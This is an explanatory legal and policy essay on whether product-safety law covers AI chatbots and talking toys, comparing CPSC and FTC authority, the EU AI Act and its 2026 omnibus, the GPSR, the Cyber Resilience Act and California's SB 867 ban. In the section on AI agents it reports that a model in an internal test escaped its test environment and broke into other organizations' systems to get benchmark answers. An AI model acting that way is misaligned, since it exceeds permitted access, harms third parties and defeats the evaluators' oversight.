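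Barthold's second argument avoids this problem. The Supreme Court has repeatedly held that Americans have a right to receive information, including communist propaganda mailed from China, and Barthold thinks that right applies whoever or whatever produced the words. The right would limit regulators as well as juries. An order from the CPSC to change what the bear says would be government control over content, and Barthold expects most such restrictions to fail strict scrutiny, the most demanding test courts apply to laws that limit speech.

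### The answers companies would stop giving

The most practical objection to strict liability is that companies would protect themselves by making their models less useful. Barthold relies on *Smith v. California* (1959), in which the Supreme Court overturned a Los Angeles bookseller's conviction for possessing an obscene book. The Court reasoned that a seller who was responsible for the content of every book would stock fewer books, and so the public would lose access to lawful ones too.

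Tone thinks the effect would be stronger for AI. A newspaper can read every sentence before printing it, but a chatbot company can't review replies in advance, so it would have to block whole subjects. It would block practical subjects first, because those are where bad advice causes injuries. People might no longer be able to ask a chatbot whether a tooth has a cavity or which chemicals are safe for cleaning a bathroom.

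This is plausible, and Character.AI's ban on children was broadly a withdrawal of this kind, although many parents would call it a sensible correction. Blocking a subject can also make users less safe. A model that refused every question about drugs would not have told Sam Nelson the dose, but it also would not have given him the warning that came before it.

The objection overstates what strict liability requires, because plaintiffs who challenge a design must often show that a reasonable alternative existed. A chatbot that won't discuss medicine at all would rarely be a reasonable alternative to one that discusses it carefully. The judges in Winter also conceded that strict liability can inhibit innovation in ordinary products, and that society tolerates this loss. Tone replies that even unsuccessful lawsuits are expensive, so a cautious company may stop its chatbot from discussing a subject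 that the law would have allowed. Nobody in this debate has measured how many useful answers companies would withhold.

Bambauer doesn't conclude from this that companies should owe no duties. She observes that careless speech used to come from a vast number of separate people, and that a few wealthy companies will now produce much of it. She thinks existing duty rules could be too broad, too narrow or both, depending on the analogies courts choose. Lidsky and Daves, in *Inevitable Errors*, propose a compromise for false statements that damage someone's reputation. AI companies would have to warn users about errors and keep search records for a limited time, and courts would then treat the companies as distributors of information. Nina Brown, another law professor, prefers to address such statements through product liability.

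### Features, words and actions

Few of these writers would limit product law to physical hazards. Bambauer, in *AI, Free Speech, and Duty*, criticizes the judge in the Character.AI case for doubting that a chatbot's output is speech, but agrees that product claims may proceed over features of the app, such as its failure to confirm users' ages. A commentary from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank, is more skeptical, treating the talk of defective design as a way of framing a case that is really about whether a chatbot's words caused harm.

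Under Bambauer's distinction, a family could complain that the toy bear had no parental controls. It is less clear whether they could complain that the bear begs their child to stay. Begging is speech, but if the company trained the model to prolong conversations, the family could say that their objection is to the training and that any other clinging sentence would have done the same harm.

Tone makes a larger concession for AI agents, which carry out tasks as well as answering questions. During an internal OpenAI test, a model escaped its test environment and broke into other organizations' systems to find the answers to the benchmark it was taking. Tone accepts that ordinary tort law can deal with damage like this, because the harm came from what the system did. But the same model may power both a chatbot and an agent, so courts would have to separate what a single system says from what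 it does. That may be hard, since a language model often acts by writing. A command that deletes a company's database is a line of text, and it does no damage until another program runs it.

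## The view that software needs product-style law of its own

A third position, between these two, keeps the tools of product law but adds duties written for software. A company would still have to report accidents, keep records that let authorities trace a product, and correct it if it proved dangerous. It would also have duties that makers of simple appliances do not, such as supplying security updates for years or retesting a model after each round of training.

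The European Union has gone furthest in putting this view into law. In *AI Act*, its overview of the EU's main AI law, the European Commission accepts that older legislation offers some protection but calls it "insufficient to address the specific challenges AI systems may bring". In California, state senator Steve Padilla wrote a ban on toys that contain chatbots. In his office's *First-In-Nation AI Toy Moratorium Moves to Governor's Desk*, Padilla said that parents already rely on toy safety laws and that the state should "apply those same standards to the technology" inside toys.

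### How the EU AI Act borrows from product law

The AI Act entered into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. *An American's Guide to the EU AI Act* (Kaminski and Selbst, 2026) traces the Act's core to the framework the EU uses for goods such as elevators and toys. Under that framework, legislators set general requirements, standards bodies write the technical details, and manufacturers show that their products conform before selling them.

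The Act sorts AI systems by risk. It bans nine practices, including social scoring and the harmful exploitation of people's vulnerabilities. The high-risk class covers safety components of regulated products, such as AI in robot-assisted surgery, and sensitive uses such as sorting job applications or scoring exams. Chatbot providers generally have a lighter duty to make clear to users that they are talking to a machine. Most other systems are subject to no specific requirements.

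Most of the Act's product-style duties apply to high-risk systems. The provider, usually the company that develops the system, must manage its risks, use suitable training data, write technical documentation and build in logging and human oversight. It must then complete a conformity assessment, a formal check that the system meets the requirements. An outside body often does this check when the risk is to physical safety, but providers mostly do it themselves when the risk is to people's rights. A provider that follows an officially recognized standard is presumed to conform, as under the GPSR.

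After release, the provider must collect data on how the system performs for as long as it is in use. It must report a serious incident within 15 days of learning about it, or within 10 days if someone has died. Serious incidents include breaches of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, so a provider may have to report a hiring tool that unlawfully rejects women as well as a surgical robot that cuts too deep. If a system doesn't conform, the provider must fix, withdraw, recall or disable it, and disabling suits software much better than it suits an appliance such as a toaster.

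### Rights are harder to measure than lead in paint

Critics object that product-safety tools were a poor choice for protecting rights. Almada and Petit (2025) argue in *The EU AI Act* that the law combines two legal traditions, product safety and fundamental rights, and that the combination can fail if it ignores their structural differences.

Many harms from software are harder to measure than physical hazards. A laboratory can compare the lead in a doll's paint with a legal limit, but there is no unit for unfairness in hiring. *The EU AI Act* (IACL-AIDC Blog) points out that product rules have so far relied on measurable quantities, while the AI Act contains almost none. *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards* (Gornet, 2024) concludes that technical standards can't certify compliance with fundamental rights, because violations depend too much on context and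 need a judge to identify them.

Kaminski and Selbst add that product law tolerates some harm. A regulator that relies on recalls accepts that a few people may be hurt before the recall, whereas the test in EU law on rights is normally whether someone has violated a right at all. They also doubt that product authorities have the necessary expertise. Early national plans gave leading roles to Finland's transport and communications agency and Italy's cybersecurity agency. The Act also gives some people a right to an explanation of a decision, but no general right to sue a provider.

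Defenders reply that the AI Act doesn't have to protect fundamental rights alone. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights still applies, and so does its data protection law, which lets people complain to a regulator and go to court. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) suggests reading the Act as an administrative tool that coordinates 27 legal systems, and describes its duties as "the idiom of product safety, not a bill of rights". Gornet, too, thinks standards can encourage good practice even if they can't settle questions of rights. The standards bodies are also under some public oversight, because the Commission can reject a standard that neglects fundamental rights and write its own specifications.

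The reply about other laws is convincing for a rejected loan applicant, who can complain to a data protection authority, but less so for a child who has grown dependent on a talking bear, because that problem isn't mainly about data. The AI Act's ban on exploiting vulnerabilities fits the child's case better because it covers vulnerability due to age, but an authority would have to show that significant harm had happened or was reasonably likely. The division of labor is also unclear. *Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act* (2025) lists basic unanswered questions, including what role market surveillance authorities will play in identifying breaches of rights.

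### Models with no particular purpose

Product law usually starts from what a product is for, but a general-purpose model has no single use. Kaminski and Selbst therefore find that such models "do not readily fit" the Act's main structure, and legislators added a separate chapter for them late in the drafting.

The developers of these models must document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of the most capable models must also evaluate them, try to provoke dangerous behavior, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The law presumes a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The models do not need a conformity assessment. The Commission's AI Office supervises the developers and can require them to correct problems.

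This chapter is a reasonable answer to the criticism. It keeps testing, reporting and corrective powers but drops the assumption of a single purpose. However, the amount of computing used to train a model is a poor guide to how it will respond to a four-year-old. A small model in a plush bear could fall below the computing threshold and still tell a child where to find knives.

Kaminski and Selbst also worry about the voluntary code of practice that developers can use to show compliance. If official standards for general-purpose models turn out stricter than the code, a company may be able to follow the code instead.

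### What the 2026 omnibus changed

The EU had barely begun to apply the AI Act when it amended the law. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the AI omnibus, entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the high-risk duties would have begun. Its preamble blames late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* gives these old and new dates:

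| Duty | Original date | New date |
| --- | --- | --- |
| High-risk uses such as hiring, education and credit | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products such as toys and medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Machine-readable labels on AI-generated content, for systems already on sale | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |

The omnibus also took most AI in machinery out of the Act's direct high-risk rules. The Commission must write equivalent requirements into machinery law. Companies must now support their staff's learning about AI rather than ensure that staff understand it, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The omnibus kept the duty to tell people that they are talking to a chatbot, and that duty has applied since 2 August 2026.

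The omnibus also made a less noticed change that could matter more for toys. It narrowed the term "safety component", which helps decide whether AI inside a product is high-risk. The omnibus's preamble now excludes systems that serve only purposes such as user assistance or convenience. Under the preamble, being part of a regulated product is also not enough to make a system a safety component. A toy company could argue that the model in its bear exists to entertain and has no safety function. It might still lose, because both law firms read the exclusion as covering systems whose failure creates no health or safety risk, and a bear that directs a child to the knives arguably creates one.

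The omnibus added one prohibition, in force since 2 December 2026, on AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. Even if the provider never intended such output, the prohibition applies when the output is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards against it. The safeguards must reflect the state of the art and account for foreseeable attempts to get around them. The provider must also correct misuse that it observes or that others report.

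This comes close to a defect test for a trained model. An authority can try to reproduce the output and then examine the safeguards, without having to find a faulty line of code or prove what the company wanted. Legislators could write the test because they had already decided which images were unacceptable, but they would find it much harder to define unacceptable affection from a toy.

### Security updates and the Cyber Resilience Act

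The EU's Cyber Resilience Act of 2024 applies product law to security flaws. It covers most hardware and software that can connect to a device or network, including the remote computing a product needs to perform its functions. Marco Almada, one of the two critics of the AI Act's hybrid design, told Kaminski and Selbst that this law avoids many of the AI Act's problems because its subject is much more technical.

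Manufacturers must not sell a product with a known exploitable vulnerability. They must also fix vulnerabilities during a support period, which lasts at least five years unless people will normally use the product for less time. Security updates must generally be free and, where appropriate, install automatically by default, but users must be able to opt out. Manufacturers must keep a list of the product's software components to make flaws easier to trace.

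Reporting duties have applied since 11 September 2026, including for products already on the market. Once a manufacturer learns that an attacker is actively exploiting a vulnerability, it has 24 hours to send the authorities an early warning and 72 hours to send a fuller notification. It must send a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. For a severe security incident, it must send the same two early reports, then a final one within a month of the second. The law's other main duties, including those on updates, apply from 11 December 2027.

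These rules would fit well if a stranger broke into the bear's connection and spoke to a child through it. They would do little about the knife answer, which came from a child's ordinary question rather than an attack. Legislators could copy the 24-hour deadline for harmful replies, but they would first have to define which replies count as harmful. Security engineers mostly agree on what a vulnerability is and can often confirm that a patch has closed it, but there is no equally settled way to confirm that a toy has stopped encouraging dependence.

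### Approving changes before a company makes them

The FDA can partly solve the problem of models that change after approval by authorizing a predetermined change control plan, under which it approves changes to a medical device in advance. Without such a plan, a maker normally needs a new FDA review before making a change that could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness. That suits a hip implant, but a company may want to retrain its scan-reading software several times a year. In December 2022 Congress gave the FDA explicit authority to approve these plans.

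The maker of an AI-enabled device submits its plan for later changes along with the device. Under FDA guidance, the plan should describe the changes, include a protocol for developing and testing them, and assess their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorizes the plan, the maker can carry out those changes without another submission as long as it follows the protocol. A significant change outside the plan still needs a new review.

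Suppose a program flags possible strokes on brain scans. Its plan could allow retraining on images from a new brand of scanner, as long as the updated program misses no more strokes and raises no more false alarms than the old version on a separate set of test scans. The plan couldn't let the program start diagnosing tumors, because that would be a new use. Similarly, under the AI Act, high-risk systems that keep learning after sale don't need a new conformity assessment for changes that the provider specified and documented in the first one.

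A toy regulator could borrow this idea by requiring the bear's maker to run an agreed set of child-safety conversations before every model change. But the stroke program has one task, and doctors can check its answers against what happened to the patient. The FDA also reviews many devices before sale, while the CPSC doesn't license toys. A toy company that rents its model would also need a contract that bars the supplier from changing the model without warning.

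### California bans the talking bear

California chose a simpler rule in SB 867, which the governor signed on 10 September 2026. Until 1 January 2031, the law bans toys that contain companion chatbots. The legislature acted ten months after a consumer group reported that a toy bear had told testers where to find knives. The bill passed the Senate unanimously and the Assembly by 74 votes to 1.

The enacted text, in GovBuddy's *SB 867* (2026), defines a toy as any physical product that a company designs, makes or markets as a plaything for children under 16. It defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that converses in a human-like way, adapts to the user, and can meet social needs, including by sustaining a relationship over several interactions. This definition excludes customer service bots, some limited video game characters, and voice-assistant speakers that neither sustain a relationship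 nor tend to provoke emotional responses. The law prohibits making or selling a covered toy but doesn't require a recall of those already in homes.

The advocacy group Children Now sponsored the bill, and the American Academy of Pediatrics in California supported it. Children Now's *SB 867*, a fact sheet for an earlier version of the bill, argued that a single flaw could reach millions of children at once and that updates can change a toy's behavior after purchase. The pediatricians feared that children would become emotionally dependent on machines that imitate empathy.

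The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 867 (Padilla)* (2026) also records the objections. The Civil Justice Association of California thought the definition of a toy was too broad and would invite lawsuits. The bill then covered products for anyone under 18. Legislators later narrowed the definition by lowering the age and specifying a physical product. The California Retailers Association wanted liability only for shops that knowingly sold a banned toy, but the final law has no such limit. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

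Enforcing a category ban is much easier than proving a defect. An inspector only has to show that the product is a toy and contains a companion chatbot. Nobody has to reproduce a dangerous reply, prove that the toy caused a child's dependence or propose a safer design. This helps most with dependence, the hardest of the bear's three faults to prove as a defect.

The ban is also cruder because it treats a carefully tested bear like a carelessly made one, so a company gains nothing in California by making its companion toy safer. It leaves the same model available through a phone app, and it may miss a toy that answers questions about knives but can't sustain a relationship. A defect finding could remove the carelessly made bear and leave the better one on sale, but it would usually come after children had used the toy.

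Supporters of SB 867 say its temporary ban will give lawmakers time to write proper standards. That is a sensible reason for a pause, but the bill doesn't require any agency to write them. If nobody does, California will face the same choice in 2031, with less experience of these toys than states that allowed their sale.

### The cost of separate law

Each new law adds to the existing ones. In the EU, toy law would cover the bear's battery, the Cyber Resilience Act its network security, and data protection law its recordings of the child. The AI Act would require the bear to make clear that it is a machine. The GPSR could cover risks that toy law leaves out, and the PLD would deal with compensation. A large toy company can hire lawyers to work out how these laws apply, but a small one may struggle.

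Overlap can also leave authorities unsure who should act. Under the omnibus, the AI Office alone generally supervises an AI system if the same company or corporate group also made the underlying general-purpose model. If a toy company uses another firm's model, a national authority may oversee the toy while the AI Office oversees the model. The omnibus lets the Commission set aside parts of the AI Act where a more specific product law gives equal protection. That should reduce duplication, but the Commission must first decide which requirements are equivalent.

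The greater drawback of writing a separate law is delay. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and its rules for high-risk AI in products won't apply until August 2028. OpenAI released ChatGPT during the drafting, which is partly why the chapter on general-purpose models looks like an addition. The Commission also proposed a separate directive on liability for AI, then abandoned it in 2025.

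Narrow rules can be enacted faster. The ban on nonconsensual intimate images took effect just over a year after the Commission proposed the omnibus, and SB 867 passed in one legislative session. Each deals with a specific harm or product that few politicians wanted to defend. A general standard for what a chatbot may say to a child would be far more contentious. For the next few years, most authorities that want to act on chatbots' conversations with children will have to use existing general safety laws.

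## Does the US Consumer Product Safety Commission have authority over software behavior?

The CPSC has authority over software that makes a physical product dangerous. It probably has none over a chatbot that isn't part of a physical product. What a talking toy says falls between these cases, and the agency's current leaders consider nearly all of it outside their authority. The statute is less clear, but the leaders' reading has the most practical effect because only the Commission can order a recall under the act.

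### "Article" and "injury" in the 1972 act

The *Consumer Product Safety Act* (1972) defines a "consumer product" as an article, or a component of one, that companies make or distribute for people to use at home, at school, in recreation "or otherwise". According to the Congressional Research Service, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, has interpreted "article" as "a distinct article of commerce". Courts read the definition broadly because the act exists to protect people. It also covers articles that consumers don't buy, such as leased goods and promotional gifts.

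The act defines a "risk of injury" as "a risk of death, personal injury, or serious or frequent illness". The word "physical" doesn't appear in that definition.

The talking bear and its charging firmware fit the first definition easily, and a burn is a personal injury. The CPSC has already dealt with software as part of a hazard or its repair in the recalls of Nest smoke alarms, Peloton treadmills and Onewheel electric boards.

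The bear's answer about knives is a harder case, partly because the model that produced it runs in a data center. The CPSC could argue that the model is a component part, since the bear can't talk without it. The toy company could reply that a component normally comes with the article, and that a model serving thousands of apps is more like the telephone network than a part of one telephone. But the CPSC may not need to win that argument, because the bear is an article whatever it connects to, and its maker chose to connect it to a model that directs small children to knives. The CPSC could treat that connection as the defect and require the toy company to change it, without claiming any power over the company that built the model.

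The CPSC would still have to show a risk of injury. A cut is plainly a personal injury, but the child has to open the drawer, and the toy company didn't make the knife. The child's role is not a serious obstacle. The CPSC has required child-resistant mechanisms on disposable lighters since the 1990s, even though a child has to flick a lighter to start a fire. In the Consumer Product Safety Act, Congress found that the "diverse nature and abilities of consumers" often leave them unable to anticipate risks, and that certainly applies to four-year-olds.

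The second point is stronger, because the bear doesn't supply the knives, whereas a lighter produces its own flame. The closest comparison is the CPSC's example of a garage exhaust fan, which endangers people only by failing to do what they rely on it to do. Parents may reasonably rely on the bear not to tell a child where to find knives, even though that isn't why they buy it.

Emotional dependence fits the definition least well. American courts sometimes compensate mental harm as a personal injury, and nothing in the act limits "illness" to the body. If a child became severely depressed because of the bear, the CPSC could at least argue that this was a serious illness. It would struggle to make that argument about a child who only prefers the bear to other children. Fifty years of CPSC practice also weigh against reading the act to cover mental harm.

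A chatbot with no hardware may fail the first definition. The user's phone is an article, but the chatbot gives the advice, so the chatbot itself would have to be an article. Everything Congress excluded from the definition is a physical thing, such as tobacco, pesticides, boats and food, which suggests that Congress was thinking of physical goods. Supporters of a broader reading could argue that companies sell chatbot subscriptions as distinct items of commerce. However, the D.C. Circuit was explaining what kind of article counts, and a court could easily decide that a subscription isn't an article at all.

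In the cases over suicides, the harm can't be dismissed as merely emotional, because the definition of injury includes death. The CPSC may still have no power to act, because no article is involved. A future Commission could try to claim that power, but it would have to persuade a court, because in 2024 the Supreme Court ended the practice of deferring to agencies' reasonable readings of unclear statutes.

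### The agency's early work on connected products and AI

The CPSC held a public hearing in May 2018 on the physical hazards of internet-connected products, leaving out privacy and data security. One of its concerns was "hazardization", in which a safe product becomes dangerous after someone changes its code, maliciously or by mistake. In January 2019 Elliot Kaye, then a commissioner, published his own nonbinding framework of safety practices for connected products.

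*Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning In Consumer Products* (2021), by CPSC staff, says that no statute specifically directs or authorizes the agency to regulate AI applications, but that consumer products with AI "integrated into them" are within its authority. It does not say whether a model on a remote server counts as integrated, and it does not address chatbots that come without a product.

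They proposed that investigators ask four questions about a product:

- Does it have AI components?
- What can the AI do?
- How does it affect consumers, including in foreseeable interactions?
- When the AI learns, is the next version still safe and reliable?

Staff had started work only on the first. Students and professors at Worcester Polytechnic Institute developed a test under which a product is capable of AI if it has data sources, algorithms, computation and connections. The test is so loose that an ordinary thermostat that downloads the weather forecast would arguably pass it, and passing would not indicate whether the thermostat was dangerous.

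The fourth question is the most useful in the talking bear case. The staff worried that a product could change as it adapted to new data or received updates over a network, making it hard for investigators to reproduce an incident. To check a parent's report of the knife answer, an investigator would need a record of which version of the model gave it, and perhaps of the whole conversation.

Every page of the report carried a notice that the Commission had not reviewed or accepted it. The staff intended to propose projects in later annual plans, including work on voluntary standards and a possible agreement with the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal measurement agency. They also expected a shortage of employees who understood software, especially AI.

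The program seems to have made little progress. Nearly four years later, Boyle (2025) wrote in *Statement of Commissioner Mary T. Boyle on Proposed Consumer Safety Technology Act* that the CPSC still "needs to build capacity" to collect and analyze data on products with AI. She was particularly worried about toys that imitate companionship and could manipulate children. The president removed her from the Commission two months later. As of January 2026, the agency had issued no formal guidance on AI toys, according to the legal blog Retail & Consumer Products Law.

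### Three senators ask about AI toys

On 15 January 2026, Senators Amy Klobuchar, Maria Cantwell and Ed Markey wrote to the commission's Acting Chairman, Peter Feldman, about chatbots in toys. Their letter, which appears in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Klobuchar, Markey Raise Concerns on the Use of AI in Toys*, cited a test in which toys discussed sexually explicit topics and helped testers find matches and knives. Two months earlier, the U.S. PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, had reported similar findings about four toys. OpenAI suspended access to its service for one of the four, a teddy bear.

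The senators asked what the CPSC had done to make AI toys safe, whether it was tracking them, and how many were in circulation. They also asked what independent testing the toys go through before sale and whether the agency needed more authority from Congress.

Feldman replied on 13 February. According to *Maryland's AI Toy Safety Act*, an article by the law firm Crowell, he wrote that the agency is not equipped to evaluate mental, emotional or psychological harm, and that doing so would go beyond the authority Congress gave it. Three days later he repeated this position to toy makers at a trade fair, saying that the CPSC "is not a content regulator" and that injury "has always meant physical injury" in the agency's history, according to the speech transcript, *Acting Chairman Peter A. Feldman of the U.S. Consumer Product Safety Commission* (2026).

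That argument from practice is reasonable, but practice can also reflect what companies sold, and for most of the agency's history they sold no toys that could hold a conversation.

Feldman also excluded physical harm unless it is "proximately caused by a product's physical characteristics or operation". Whether a cut that follows from the bear's knife answer counts may depend on whether "physical" describes only "characteristics" or also "operation". If it describes only "characteristics", the cut might count, because talking is part of how the bear operates. If it describes both, the cut probably doesn't count, because nothing physical went wrong with the bear. A company would also argue that the bear didn't proximately cause the cut, because the child's decision to open the drawer broke the chain of causation.

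He did claim "clear and sufficient" authority over physical hazards in toys that contain AI, and reminded manufacturers to report any harm they learn about. If a parent complains that a child followed the bear's directions and needed stitches, a careful lawyer would tell the toy company to report it. The company might conclude from the speech that the CPSC has no interest, but a speech doesn't change the reporting duty.

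Feldman requested no new powers and looked to industry to write standards. A private standards body writes the main US toy standard, ASTM F963, and revisions to it generally become mandatory unless the Commission decides that they don't improve safety. So a committee of toy makers, consumer groups and technical experts could turn a rule about AI toys' conversations into federal law without a new act of Congress. But Feldman wanted standards "consistent with our statutory construction", so a rule against fostering dependence would probably meet resistance.

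States have more freedom to act as a result, because under the act a CPSC safety standard in force generally prevents states from imposing different requirements for the same risk of injury. An agency that disclaims authority over a toy's conversation is unlikely to issue such a standard. Retail & Consumer Products Law reported that Maryland legislators proposed rules for AI toys the day before Feldman's reply. California has since passed SB 867, a temporary ban on toys with companion chatbots.

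### Why injury data may miss a talking toy

Feldman told the toy makers that the agency's injury data showed no evidence that AI in toys had hurt a child. This is limited reassurance, because the data can miss harm caused by what a toy says. The agency's main source is the National Electronic Injury Surveillance System, which collects reports from a sample of hospital emergency rooms. The system works well when a toy burns someone, because the parent blames the toy and the hospital records it. If a child cut a finger after talking to an AI teddy bear, the hospital would probably record a knife injury. A child who had become dependent on the bear would probably not go to an emergency room.

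The CPSC is now trying to collect far more data. In a letter to Feldman, the Office of Senator Markey (2026) objected that the agency was pressing large hospital systems for the names, addresses and diagnoses of every emergency patient, including people with injuries unrelated to consumer products, such as contact with stingrays. The office accused the agency of exceeding its jurisdiction, which Feldman says he wants to avoid with AI toys. Feldman describes the project as a modernization that will produce better safety data. Even complete hospital records would rarely show what a toy had said before an injury, so the agency would still need complaints from parents, reports from companies or its own tests.

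### Staff, money and commissioners

A broader reading of the act would be of little use if the CPSC lacked the staff to apply it. In 2017 the agency had about 560 employees and a budget of $126 million, according to the Congressional Research Service. By 2024 its budget had grown, but its staff had not. The 2026 budget request would cut staff by roughly 16 percent, leaving about one employee for every 33 types of product the agency oversees. Wikipedia's *United States Consumer Product Safety Commission* puts the requested budget at $135 million.

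The administration has also proposed closing the CPSC and moving its work to the Department of Health and Human Services, according to Consumer Reports' *CPSC Budget Request Would Eliminate Agency, Jeopardize Public Safety*. Consumer Reports' autumn 2026 article *The Tiny Government Agency That Protects Americans From Dangerous Products Is Broken* described former employees' fears that more than a year of cuts had left the agency weaker than ever.

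The Commission has five seats. It normally needs three members for a quorum, or two if only three are serving. If only two members remain, they can act for six months, but the act makes no such allowance for a single member. After the August 2025 resignation left Feldman as the only member, Product Safety Letter, a trade publication, reported that he had received sole power to take steps that usually involve a majority. A company facing a contested order that year would have had an obvious ground for challenging it, since the Commission lacked a quorum.

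The CPSC has had three commissioners since September 2026, so two votes could be enough to adopt a different position on AI toys. A change looks unlikely soon, because the president chose both new members and Feldman has described the agency's approach to AI as consistent with the administration's wider policy of promoting innovation.

Feldman disputes that the agency has been weakened. He points to its 542 recalls and safety warnings in 2025, the most in its history, which covered 26 million products. The agency also sent almost 90,000 notices asking for third-party sellers' listings to be removed. The previous record for recalls and warnings was 369, set in 2024, according to the Consumer Federation of America's *Consumer Product Safety Commission*. The federation welcomed the agency's work but took the rising numbers as evidence that dangerous goods were flooding into American homes.

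The increase of nearly half shows that a smaller agency can still issue many recalls and warnings, but it is poor evidence about software. Feldman said most of the dangerous products were imports, and gave the example of counterfeit dolls that could choke a child. An inspector can measure a small part in minutes but can't do the same with a chatbot's replies.

The CPSC is hiring people with AI expertise, but mainly to improve its own work. Its AI strategy opens with plans to use AI to spot hazards and set priorities. Those employees might be able to test a talking toy if asked, so the shortage is partly the agency's choice.

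### What the Federal Trade Commission can do

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, can act without finding an article or a physical injury. It can investigate a chatbot on a phone as readily as one in a toy bear. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies, including OpenAI and Character Technologies, to explain how they test companion chatbots for harm to children.

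The FTC's most straightforward power is over deceptive marketing. If a company advertises an AI toy bear as safe for preschoolers and the bear tells them where to find knives, the FTC can challenge the advertisement. The Office of Senator Tammy Duckworth's *Duckworth, Gillibrand Demand Trump Administration Protect Our Children* (2026) announced a letter urging the FTC to investigate whether Mattel and other toy companies were marketing unsuitable AI toys to parents. The two senators noted OpenAI's own warning that ChatGPT is not meant for children under 13, which would make it hard for a company to defend putting such a model in a toy for younger children.

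The FTC also enforces the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, which generally requires a parent's consent before an online service collects personal information from a child under 13. Violations carry civil penalties. The law can apply to the bear's recordings of a child's voice, but it doesn't regulate the bear's replies.

To challenge the replies themselves, the FTC would probably have to argue that the company's conduct was unfair. It would need to show that the conduct causes or is likely to cause substantial injury, that consumers can't reasonably avoid the injury, and that benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh it. Safety risks can count as substantial injury, so the knife answer might qualify. Dependence is harder because, under the FTC's 1980 policy statement, emotional harm ordinarily isn't enough. The agency would have a better case if the company had deliberately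 trained the bear to beg children to stay, especially if heavier use made the company more money.

The FTC has no equivalent of the CPSC's recall process, and it usually can't fine a company for a first violation of the general ban on unfair and deceptive practices. It can order the company to stop and seek penalties if the company disobeys. In a deception case, though, the company may be able to comply by changing the advertisement without changing the bear.

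## Does the EU's general safety duty reach chatbots and other software?

The European Commission thinks the EU's General Product Safety Regulation (GPSR) covers chatbots, even when they aren't part of a physical product. The regulation's wording can support that reading, but its definition of a product doesn't mention software, and some lawyers think legislators left it out deliberately. The current leaders of the US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) claim far less authority for their own agency.

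### Any item that consumers are likely to use

Article 3 of the EU's General Product Safety Regulation (GPSR), *Regulation (EU) 2023/988*, defines a product as "any item" that is intended for consumers or that they are likely to use. The item may be free, connected to other items, or supplied as part of a service.

When judging whether a product is safe, authorities must consider its foreseeable use, including "the actual duration of use". Legislators probably had worn-out appliances in mind, but the phrase also fits a talking toy bear that may become harmful only after hundreds of conversations. Any product that fails the safety test is "dangerous", so an authority doesn't have to identify or classify a defect. However, it can't call a chatbot dangerous merely because a competitor's is safer or because the company could have made its own safer.

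Article 6 lists what to consider in a safety assessment, including, where the nature of the product requires it, cybersecurity features and the product's "evolving, learning and predictive functionalities". The second item could cover a toy bear that adapts to a child over several months, or a chatbot that its maker keeps retraining. But Article 6 does not limit how far a product may change or specify how to test it, so a company must consider the changes and decide for itself how much testing is enough.

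The list also requires assessors to consider separate items meant to "determine, change or complete" the way a product works, a less noticed requirement that may matter more for the bear. The bear's remote model fits this description almost exactly, so assessors must consider its effect on the bear whether or not it counts as a component.

The GPSR's articles refer to health but not specifically to mental health. The preamble cites the World Health Organization's definition of health, which includes mental and social well-being, and states that companies should consider the mental health risks of digitally connected products, especially for children. A preamble can guide a court's interpretation of the articles, but it doesn't create duties of its own.

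### The Commission's reading and the case against it

In its guidelines of November 2025, the European Commission interprets "any item" to include intangible items, such as apps and software, "including for example chatbots". It also tells companies that a product's design should not harm people's cognitive abilities or cause depression, anxiety or poor sleep. The Commission's *EU General Product Safety Regulation Frequently asked questions* adds that the GPSR regulates only the safety aspects of software. A safety authority may therefore be concerned with a chatbot that suggests a dangerous dose of a sedative, but not with one that gets the date of a battle wrong.

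The Commission first put this position in writing on 27 November 2024, about two weeks before the GPSR began to apply. Until then, according to Mason Hayes & Curran's *Application of the General Product Safety Regulation to Software*, the consensus was that the law covered physical products, and covered software only as a component that affected their safety. *European Commission* (2024), a client alert from the law firm Cooley, called the new position controversial.

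The lawyer Nils Lölfing had already argued the opposite in *Part 1*, an article for the law firm Bird & Bird. The article concludes that the GPSR covers AI built into physical products, such as a smart refrigerator, but not stand-alone AI software. Lölfing pointed out that EU legislators expressly included software in the new PLD but not in the GPSR, though they worked on both laws at around the same time. A Commission report had also recommended including software. Lölfing inferred that the omission was deliberate.

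The GPSR's history supports that inference. In February 2022, Dita Charanzová, the European Parliament's lead member on the bill, argued against including software, asking how anyone would link it to a safety problem, what standards would apply and which authority would supervise it (Niang, *MEPs’ compromise effort on proposed EU General Product Safety Regulation*). *No, standalone software isn’t a “product”*, a technology industry blog post from Project DISCO, responded to lawmakers who wanted to add intangible items to the bill. So legislators knew about the question when they adopted a definition that doesn't mention software. Taylor Wessing (2025), another law firm, calls the Commission's inclusion of pure software questionable given that process.

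Other parts of the text support Lölfing's reading. Legislators mentioned software when they defined an online interface and when they required companies to trace software "embedded into" a product, so they could easily have mentioned it in the definition of a product. In the preamble's discussion of refunds for digital content, they referred to DVDs and memory cards that carry the content.

The Commission's best argument is that legislators chose about the broadest phrase they could have, "any item". They also said in the preamble that they wanted to fill gaps, because the EU can't write a separate law for every product that companies may develop. Dangerous advice is also no less dangerous when it comes from an app.

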